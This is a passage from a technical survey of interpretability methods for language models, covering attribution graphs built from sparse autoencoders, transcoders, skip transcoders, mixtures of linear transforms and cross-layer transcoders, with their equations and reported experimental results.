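$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u'-u).$$

The three factors are how strongly the output depends on $d$, how strongly $d$ depends on $u$, and how far $u$ moves. The residual stream requires a correction because a feature in it can influence the next layer's stream either directly or through the heads and MLP in between, which have their own nodes. To avoid counting the indirect routes twice, Marks and colleagues subtract the product of derivatives along each of them. They then apply a separate threshold to the edges. In the circuits they drew, node thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 and edge thresholds from 0.001 to 0.04.

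They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. One such prompt is "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do" despite the plural noun in between. The score $m$ compares the log-probabilities of the two verb forms. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} ,$$

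where $m(C)$ is the average score when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every node fixed. A perfectly faithful circuit scores 1.

The version that Marks, Rager and colleagues published in 2025 also covers Gemma-2-2B. About 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. Neuron circuits needed around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Marks and colleagues also tested the completeness of their circuits by removing a circuit and checking whether the rest of the model could still do the task. This is a different idea from the completeness of an attribution method. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated performance, compared with hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

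The comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage over neurons. The "neurons" include coordinates of the residual stream, which we have no reason to expect to be individually meaningful, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds sparse circuits of MLP neurons using a different attribution rule, RelP. Each error node also counts as one node even though it carries an entire vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell sharply. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test prompts used different words.

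The faithfulness test concerns only nodes. It fixes the nodes outside the circuit and keeps all connections among the remaining ones, including those below the edge threshold. It therefore provides good evidence that a small set of features matters for agreement, but little evidence that the drawn edges are correct.

Marks and colleagues raised the node threshold to get circuits small enough to read, which reduced the Pythia circuit for agreement across a relative clause to 86 nodes. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form. Others detect the boundaries of the clause and help carry the subject's number to its end. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares more than 85% of its features with this one, which suggests a common mechanism. But the 86-node circuit has a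 faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to change a model's behaviour, with a procedure they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. They found a circuit for the classifier, read text that activated each feature, and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. They removed 55 of 67 features for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

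The table gives the accuracy at identifying profession on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% |

Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. Removing the 55 neurons most responsible for Pythia's use of gender raised accuracy only to 75.5%, and identifying those neurons requires balanced data.

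A follow-up on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task was too easy to show that circuits are useful. Removing only the 10 features in the SAE directly after Pythia's embeddings gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a classifier on an early layer gave 93.7% without any SAE. The criticism is of the dataset rather than SHIFT, but the results show that the experiment needed little more than a list of gendered words. Because SHIFT chooses features by their node scores, the experiment gives no more support to the edges than the agreement tests do.

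### Why edges through an MLP are dense and change with the input

Suppose feature $i$ adds the direction $d_i$ to an MLP's input $h$, and an SAE on the MLP's output detects feature $j$ with the encoder direction $e_j$. While feature $j$ is active, and with normalisation held fixed, the derivative between them is a sum over neurons:

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_i}=\sum_u\left(e_j\cdot w^{\text{out}}_u\right)\,g'\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_u\cdot h\right)\left(w^{\text{in}}_u\cdot d_i\right).$$

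An SAE feature usually spans many neurons, so $d_i$ overlaps with the input vectors of many of them and $e_j$ with many of their output vectors. A sum of hundreds or thousands of such terms is rarely zero, and neither SAE's training encourages it to be. Most pairs of active features therefore have some connection, and researchers must choose a threshold to get a sparse graph.

The factor $g'$ makes the edge depend on the input. For a ReLU, it is 1 for neurons above their threshold and 0 for the rest. If feature $i$ raises the inputs of two neurons by 1 each, and feature $j$ reads the first neuron with weight +1 and the second with weight −1, the edge is +1 when only the first neuron is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when both are. Other features determine which neurons are on.

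This also makes averages over many prompts hard to interpret. If an edge is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is zero. The method of Marks and colleagues would drop the edge even though it matters on every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using large attributions to choose which edges to check by ablation or patching.

The graph-drawing method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is now mainly of historical interest. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that uses transcoder circuits instead of SAE circuits, because transcoders allow exact edge weights once attention and normalisation are held fixed. They describe the earlier gradient methods as faster than ablation but lower in quality.

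### When removing one feature switches on another

The SAE, rather than the model, causes another problem for SAE graphs. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps only the highest-scoring feature ($k=1$), and two features score 1.00 and 0.98. An intervention that lowers the first score by 0.03 changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0, 0.98). A graph based on derivatives predicts (0.97, 0) instead, because the derivatives are calculated with the choice of active feature held fixed.

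In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested public TopK SAEs for three small Pythia models and found that removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. For one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, the standard graph predicted the change in activations with a median relative error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, in which features don't compete to be active, the standard graph's error was 0.075. Over a single layer, the derivatives were therefore fairly accurate, and most of the error came from the TopK rule.

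Better predictions of the features did not give better predictions of the output. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference between verb forms on an agreement task. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another among the top $k$, the SAE's reconstruction jumps even if the model's activation barely moves, and the reconstruction error jumps the opposite way. Li's test kept that error fixed, so it included the jump in the reconstruction but not the opposite jump in the error.

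Multiplying edge weights along a longer path is also unreliable, because a path that runs only through features loses whatever the error term would have carried. When Li predicted features two layers later by going through the features of the SAE in between, the standard graph's error was 0.884. Carrying the derivative through the residual stream, without using the middle SAE, reduced the error to 0.053. These measurements come from very small models, but the explanation applies to any TopK SAE with substantial reconstruction error.

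Li also compared graphs from SAEs trained with different random seeds by writing one SAE's features as combinations of another's. This recovered 85% of a graph's squared magnitude when the second graph kept all its features, but 47% when it kept only the active ones. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Features that narrowly missed being active may therefore also explain some of the disagreement that Nelson and colleagues found between separately trained SAEs.

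### Splitting the forward pass with DePass

Some newer attribution rules avoid derivatives. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, divide each activation vector into components, for example one for each input token, and carry the components forward through the model separately. They hold the attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations at the values from the original run. Each component then passes through attention and normalisation independently. An MLP neuron needs an extra rule for dividing its output. If component $c$ is the vector $x_c$, its share of the output of neuron $u$ is

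$$\alpha_{c,u}=\frac{\exp\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_u\cdot x_c\right)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_u\cdot x_{c'}\right)} .$$

The shares sum to one, so the components add up to the model's true activation. In the earlier single-ReLU example, this rule gives each input 0.5, the same as integrated gradients.

The shares can add up correctly and still be wrong. If a third component contributed nothing to the ReLU's input, it would still get 16% of the credit, because $e^0=1$. A component that pushes the neuron towards zero also gets a positive share. The result also depends on how one divides the input. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, "Catal" and "onia" receive 6.16 and 1.27 as separate components, a total of 7.43, but "Catalonia" as a single component receives 6.38. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and justify it by its results. On a set of factual prompts,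 removing the 10% of tokens that it ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer by 81%, compared with 65% and 59% for two other ways of dividing a neuron's output.

In another test, placing a false statement before a factual question cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 57.5% to 10.2%. A linear classifier then flagged tokens whose activations looked untruthful. Removing the flagged tokens raised accuracy to 25.7%. Using DePass to trace the flagged activations back to the input tokens responsible, and removing those input tokens instead, raised it to 43.1%. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better than direct removal in 10 of 12 comparisons. DePass took 7 seconds to score all 11,008 neurons in one layer of Llama-2-7B, compared with 321 seconds for ablation.

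The evidence for SAE features is a few case studies. In one, a climate change feature in Llama-3.1-8B has an activation of 7.5 on the word "environmental" late in a passage. DePass assigns 9.4 to the word "climate" much earlier, −0.7 to "environmental" itself, and smaller contributions to other words. This is plausible, but Hong and colleagues did not remove "climate" to see whether the feature turned off, and the case studies trace features back to tokens rather than to earlier features. Because DePass holds attention weights fixed, it also cannot explain why the model moved information from "climate" to "environmental". Hong and colleagues note that extending it to the QK circuit would mean tracking pairs of components, so the computation would grow with the square of the number of components.

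## Transcoders: replacing a layer with sparse features

Edges between SAE features are hard to describe because they pass through the original MLP, where the size of an edge depends on which neurons are above threshold. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It is a wide, sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. The nonlinearity is then inside each feature, and the connections between features are linear.

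### Equations and edges

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, carried out the first detailed study of transcoders. If $x$ is the input to the MLP, the transcoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_d z+b_d ,$$

and training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

An SAE has nearly the same equations as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input. Feature $i$ of a transcoder has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_e$) in the MLP's input space and a decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_d$) in the MLP's output space.

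Now take feature $i$ in one layer and feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token. Feature $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. Before its ReLU, feature $j$ therefore receives

$$e_j\cdot x'+b_j=\sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)+\text{terms from embeddings, attention and biases},$$

where $x'$ is the later layer's input and normalisation scales are constant. The attribution from $i$ to $j$ is

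$$A_{i\to j}=z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Unlike the activation $z_i$, the virtual weight $d_i\cdot e_j$ does not depend on the input, so a researcher can calculate it once from the transcoders' weights.

Suppose the virtual weight is 0.5 and feature $j$ has a bias of −1 and no other sources. If $z_i=4$, the contribution is 2 and feature $j$ has an activation of 1. If $z_i=1$, the contribution is 0.5 and feature $j$ stays off. The virtual weight is the same on both inputs, but the connection affects later layers only on the first.

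A feature at an earlier position $s$ can also reach position $t$ through an attention head. Its contribution is $a_{ts}\,z_i\,(e_j\cdot W_{OV}d_i)$, where $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight. Dunefsky and colleagues keep these weights fixed at their values from the original run.

A ReLU is an obstacle in an MLP but acceptable in a transcoder, even though both consist of two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the transcoder's hidden units are themselves the sparse features in the graph. An edge between transcoder features therefore ends at the next ReLU, whereas an edge between SAE features has to cross thousands of hidden neurons.

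Fixed weights also let researchers study a feature without a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues compute a feature's "de-embedding", the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how strongly each token would activate the feature directly. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. An intervention on a single prompt could show that this feature activated a later one on that prompt, but not whether a feature for English surnames would have done the same.

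### Comparison with SAEs

To test whether learning a layer's computation makes features less sparse or less accurate, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP's output with each dictionary's output and measured the model's prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At the same L0, transcoders matched or beat SAEs in all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both methods, so better tuning might have helped the SAEs.

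They also compared interpretability by looking at the strongest examples for 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, too small a difference to favour either method. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

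Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran a stronger test on a language model whose true units are known, a five-layer model they trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active on a token, so its output is a sum of 8 vectors from a known list. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For each true output vector, they found the most similar decoder vector in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower.

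This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task of reconstructing the same vector it reads. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is also a weakness, because the SAE can use any directions that happen to combine into the right output, while the transcoder must also learn which inputs trigger each direction.

The transcoder still scored higher when the researchers changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them (with 4 active, for instance, the similarities were 0.661 and 0.378). But the test suits transcoders, because the sparse MLP has almost the same form as a transcoder. An ordinary dense MLP may not have such sparse units to recover.

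Tang and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their synthetic benchmark, possibly because it had less superposition. Their 1,000 features shared 768 dimensions, while the 8,192 neurons here share only 256, so an SAE here has many more ways to combine wrong directions into the right output.

### Reading circuits from the weights

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, calculate how much each earlier feature and attention head contributes to it, keep the largest contributors, and repeat the process for each of them. They then merge the resulting paths into one graph.

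They tried this on nine randomly chosen features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. To avoid seeing only what they expected, they did not look at the text that activated each feature. They could use only the weights and the activations on prompts identified only by number.

One feature was strongly active on token 37 of a hidden prompt. The largest contributions to its activation came from semicolon features at the same token, a year feature one token earlier, a feature two tokens earlier, and an open-parenthesis feature six tokens earlier. The feature two tokens earlier had strong virtual weights from first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames. The researchers guessed that the original feature detected semicolons in lists of citations. When they revealed the prompt, it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

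First-layer features mostly respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active is close to reading the prompt. In six of the studies, the researchers therefore also avoided using first-layer activations and relied more heavily on the weights. These studies show that researchers can use virtual weights to work out what activates a feature. They don't test whether removing the features in a circuit would have the predicted effect.

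The second application was to a known circuit. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict a year after 37. Earlier work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced much of this ability to the MLP in layer 10 (counting from 0). Dunefsky and colleagues used all 100 prompts of this form and examined the transcoder features whose activations varied most across them. The top features respond to years in a certain range and raise the logits of later years. The weights supported this explanation. The strongest connections into these features through one attention head came from features for two-digit numbers, even though such numbers make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens.

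They then kept only the $k$ most variable features, or the $k$ most variable neurons, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance, because it raised the logits of all years about equally. Without that feature, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. But they identified the 24th feature as the problem only after seeing the drop, and even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

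### Linear computation graphs

Ge and colleagues extended the idea to a whole model. They used transcoders for the MLPs of GPT-2 small and SAEs for its embeddings and attention outputs. With attention weights fixed, every edge in the resulting graph is linear, and an active feature $u$ has the value

$$a_u=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v k_{v,u}\,a_v\Big),$$

where $k_{v,u}$ is the weight of the edge from $v$ to $u$. One forward pass and one backward pass give the attributions for the whole graph.

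The usual way to prune such a graph is to calculate all attributions to the output and then drop the nodes below a threshold. This can overrate a node whose influence passes mainly through dropped nodes. Suppose feature $p$ contributes 6 to an output of 9 and feature $q$ contributes the other 3. An earlier feature $r$ supplies 2 of $p$'s 6 and all of $q$'s 3, and another feature $s$ supplies the remaining 4 of $p$'s. With a threshold of 3.5, the usual method drops $q$ but keeps $r$, because $r$'s total attribution is 5. Hierarchical attribution, the method of Ge and colleagues, prunes during the backward pass. It drops $q$ first, which leaves $r$ with an attribution of 2, and then drops $r$ too. On 20 prompts about which of two people receives an object, hierarchical attribution recovered more of the correct answer's logit than the usual method at the same graph size.

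Linearity also gives a quick way to score a pruned graph. Ge and colleagues prove that the output's value equals the sum of the attributions of the graph's leaves, which are the nodes with no incoming edges. In the example, $r$ and $s$ contribute $5+4=9$ before pruning, and $s$ alone contributes 4 afterwards. (Error terms are leaves too, but Ge and colleagues remove them because they have no interpretation.)

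This score requires no ablations. Ge and colleagues count that as an advantage, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate when researchers remove a component. But the score is calculated with every ReLU and attention weight held fixed, so it cannot show what would happen after a removal. In the earlier two-bit example, dictionary Q would get a perfect score even though its graph wrongly predicts the effect of removing a bit.

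One of Ge and colleagues' circuits shows why the graph needs negative edges. It involves a layer 1 feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", at the token "3", a feature for opening brackets contributed 314% of the layer 1 feature's activation, and a feature for closing brackets cancelled most of the excess. On average, 84% of the opening-bracket contributions passed through a single attention head. The network therefore tracks nesting roughly by subtracting closing brackets from opening ones.

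### Skip transcoders

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to spend features on it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed the skip transcoder in 2025, which adds a learned matrix from the input straight to the output:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MLP}}(x)=W_d z+b_d+W_{\text{skip}}\,x .$$

The features can then mainly model the nonlinear part. Each edge is still an activation times a fixed weight. If feature $i$ reaches feature $j$ through the skip matrix of a layer in between, the contribution is $z_i\,(e_j\cdot W_{\text{skip}}d_i)$.

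For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with and without skip matrices for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Skip matrices reduced reconstruction error at a given L0. In an attribution graph for one prompt on the 1B model, they reduced the number of features needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output. Skip matrices also improved cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. However, the number of features fell partly because the skip matrix computes some of the layer's output but isn't counted as a node in the graph.

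Small errors can build up when transcoders replace many layers at once. *DifFRACT* (2026) tested this in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] by replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders, without error correction. On 512 prompts, the resulting images were qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses ordinary per-layer transcoders to find circuits in the Qwen-3 language models.

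### Narrow features and low-rank Jacobians

Each transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue that this makes transcoders "shatter" computation into very narrow pieces, such as separate addition features for particular pairs of digits. Another example is moving three days forward around the circle of weekdays, which takes seven separate edges, one for each starting day. Lindsey and colleagues expect that capturing a whole model this way would take an astronomical number of features. A transcoder may also produce the right output through a mechanism the model doesn't have, a concern Chris Olah discusses in a 2025 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

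The same restriction shows up in the Jacobian. While the set of active features stays the same, the transcoder's Jacobian is

$$J_{\mathrm{TC}}=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^\top .$$

Each term has rank one, so the rank of the sum is at most the number of active features. If 50 features are active in a stream of 2,560 dimensions, there are at least 2,510 independent directions in which a small change to the input has no effect on the transcoder's output. The original MLP may respond to changes in many of these directions.

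A common measure of the mismatch is the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, with each matrix treated as one long vector. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian, which measure how strongly it responds along its main directions, then the best possible similarity for a matrix of rank $k$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}} .$$

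With 2,560 equal singular values and $k=64$, the ceiling is only 0.16. Real MLPs respond more strongly in some directions than in others, so their ceiling is higher.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They also tested keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features. In the late layers of several Gemma 3 models, this scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and got most of the way to the ceiling. Transcoders therefore fall short of what the limit on rank allows, so that limit is only part of the problem.

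A skip matrix removes the limit on rank, but it adds the same matrix to the Jacobian on every input. A more flexible option is to learn many matrices and use only a few on each input.

### Mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues call their version of this idea a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT). It approximates the MLP by

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x .$$

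The first factor is a gate, a single number that sets whether and how strongly transform $t$ is active. The product $U_tV_t$ is a low-rank matrix that acts on the whole input. In the weekday example, one transform of rank 2 could rotate the circle for all seven days. As with a transcoder, training pushes the output to match the MLP's and penalises activity. The penalty multiplies each gate by the size (Frobenius norm) of its matrix, so shrinking the gate and enlarging the matrix to compensate does not reduce the penalty.

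The best results came from mixing ranks between 32 and 512. For every transform of rank 512, there were 2 of rank 256, 4 of rank 128, 8 of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32. The transforms of each rank therefore had roughly the same total number of parameters.

Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave both methods the same parameter counts and doubled the parameters and training steps together, so each doubling quadrupled the compute. At the same L0, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders that used 1,024 times as much compute, the largest of which had about 10 million features. The transcoders had nearly stopped improving at that scale, though Lindsey and colleagues note that poor tuning could explain this.

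Matching L0 favors MOLTs in this comparison. A rank-32 transform has about 32 times as many weights as a transcoder feature, and a rank-512 transform has about 512 times as many. Describing a computation with ten active transforms therefore takes a much longer description than with ten active features, though both have an L0 of 10.

The Jacobian results come from a different model with 18 layers. At the same L0, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders. Larger transcoders were less faithful than smaller ones by this measure, while MOLTs were more stable. Higher rank is a natural explanation, since ten active transforms of rank 32 allow a Jacobian of rank up to 320, compared with 10 for ten active transcoder features.

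A transform has no fixed output direction, so it cannot serve as an ordinary node in an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues instead use features from another dictionary, such as SAEs, as the nodes and label each edge with the transforms that carried it. With the gates fixed, the part of the edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$ that passes through transform $t$ is

$$\phi_t\,z_i\,\left(e_j\cdot U_tV_t\,d_i\right),$$

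where $\phi_t$ is the value of the gate, $d_i$ is the first feature's decoder vector and $e_j$ is the second's encoder vector. This resembles the formula for attention, with the gate in place of the attention weight and $U_tV_t$ in place of $W_{OV}$.

It was fairly easy to see when a transform was active. For example, one responded to full stops and another to Spanish text. It was harder to interpret what the transforms did. Listing the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly gave confusing results, probably because of interference weights. Attribution graphs for particular prompts were more informative, but many edges passed through transforms for common words such as "is" or "Assistant". Other transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carried the edge from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary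 and do not claim that MOLTs are better overall.

### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar design called Mixture of Decoders (MxD). It keeps a dense hidden layer $h=\phi(Ex)$ of the same width as the original MLP's and passes it through a few of $N$ linear "experts":

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n\,W_n h .$$

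Only the $K$ largest gates $a_n$ are nonzero. With 21,490 experts for GPT-2 small, storing a separate full matrix for each would take about 51 billion parameters, which is impractical. Oldfield and colleagues instead set $W_n=\mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D$, where all experts share the matrix $D$ and each has its own vector $c_n$, which takes 19 million parameters. If $c_n$ contains no zeros, the diagonal matrix is invertible and $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, so an expert can have full rank even when very few experts are active.

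They trained MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders for layers of four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every sparsity level they tested, replacing an MLP with an MxD raised the model's prediction loss less than replacing it with either kind of transcoder. The MxD's reconstruction error was also up to ten times lower. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, and at steering the model's text towards a theme. In each MxD, one expert tended to perform a common transformation for all inputs, so the others could specialise.

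For attribution, however, the design has a serious drawback. Because the experts share $D$ and $h$, the whole sum equals

$$\Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) * (Dh),$$

where $*$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The active experts only rescale the coordinates of a dense MLP's output. The effect of an earlier feature still has to pass through every neuron in $h$, so even with the gates fixed, its edge to a later feature depends on the input. A MOLT avoids this because its matrices act directly on $x$. MxDs are therefore more attractive as accurate replacements for a layer than as a way to obtain simple edges. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms also have narrower, more interpretable roles than the experts in an MxD, but they have not compared the two.

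### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The case for transcoders assumes that neurons are poor units. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked how much the learned features differ from neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations, so they counted each one as two units.

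Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but are active much more often than other features. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, they made up 58% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. They accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining features reached about 0.05.

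Two TopK transcoders trained with different random seeds, each with a million features, had only 22,000 features in common, and about half of these were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 signed neurons, so a far larger dictionary found few additional stable units. But this result depends on the training method. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features shared 67,000 across seeds, and at most 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not know what the others represent.

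They also replaced each MLP with its most active neurons followed by one learned linear map. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore has little effect on the model's predictions. However, the comparison favors the neurons, because their linear map was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, while standard transcoders are trained only on reconstruction.

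Transcoders did much better than neurons on rare, specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature or neuron that best detected each phrase in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase for 76% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. In another example, the model translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features or they appear only in the transcoder.

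## Cross-layer transcoders and the attribution graph

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) share a problem with SAEs. When several layers build up or repeat a feature, it becomes a chain of near-copies in the graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate transcoders with one cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which they used to draw attribution graphs for single prompts. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

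### Encoder, decoders and losses

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The activations of the CLT's features at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^\ell\,x^\ell\right).$$

JumpReLU sets values below a feature's learned threshold to zero. The CLT then estimates the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

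$$\hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

A feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. In a CLT with 17 layers, for example, a feature in layer 3 has 15 decoder vectors, which can all point in different directions.

Training minimises the sum of two losses,

$$L_{\text{MSE}}=\sum_\ell\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^\ell\right).$$

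The first term penalises reconstruction error in every layer. In the second, $\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. Tanh rises roughly in a straight line from zero and then levels off at 1. A clearly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty whether its activation is large or very large, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

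The penalty is also about $\lambda$ however many layers the feature writes to. A chain of ten similar features in ten layers has a penalty of about $10\lambda$, while a single feature that writes to all ten has a penalty of about $\lambda$. Merging such a chain into one feature therefore lowers the loss wherever that feature can replace the whole chain.

This repetition can keep a feature from weakening in later layers. In many models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and each part of the model rescales it before reading it. If the vector doubles in length, later layers receive an early feature at half its original strength unless another layer writes it again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph built with PLTs contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which collapse into features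 in layer 1 with a CLT. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 edges with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

The drawback of merging is that the CLT no longer has the same causal structure as the model. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way too, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

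### Size and accuracy

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model, and CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The table describes the largest CLT for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
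| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |

A replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of all the MLP outputs, while its attention heads work as usual. The most demanding test is to run it from start to finish and compare its most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two tokens matched on 50% of prompts. PLTs with the same total number of features did worse.

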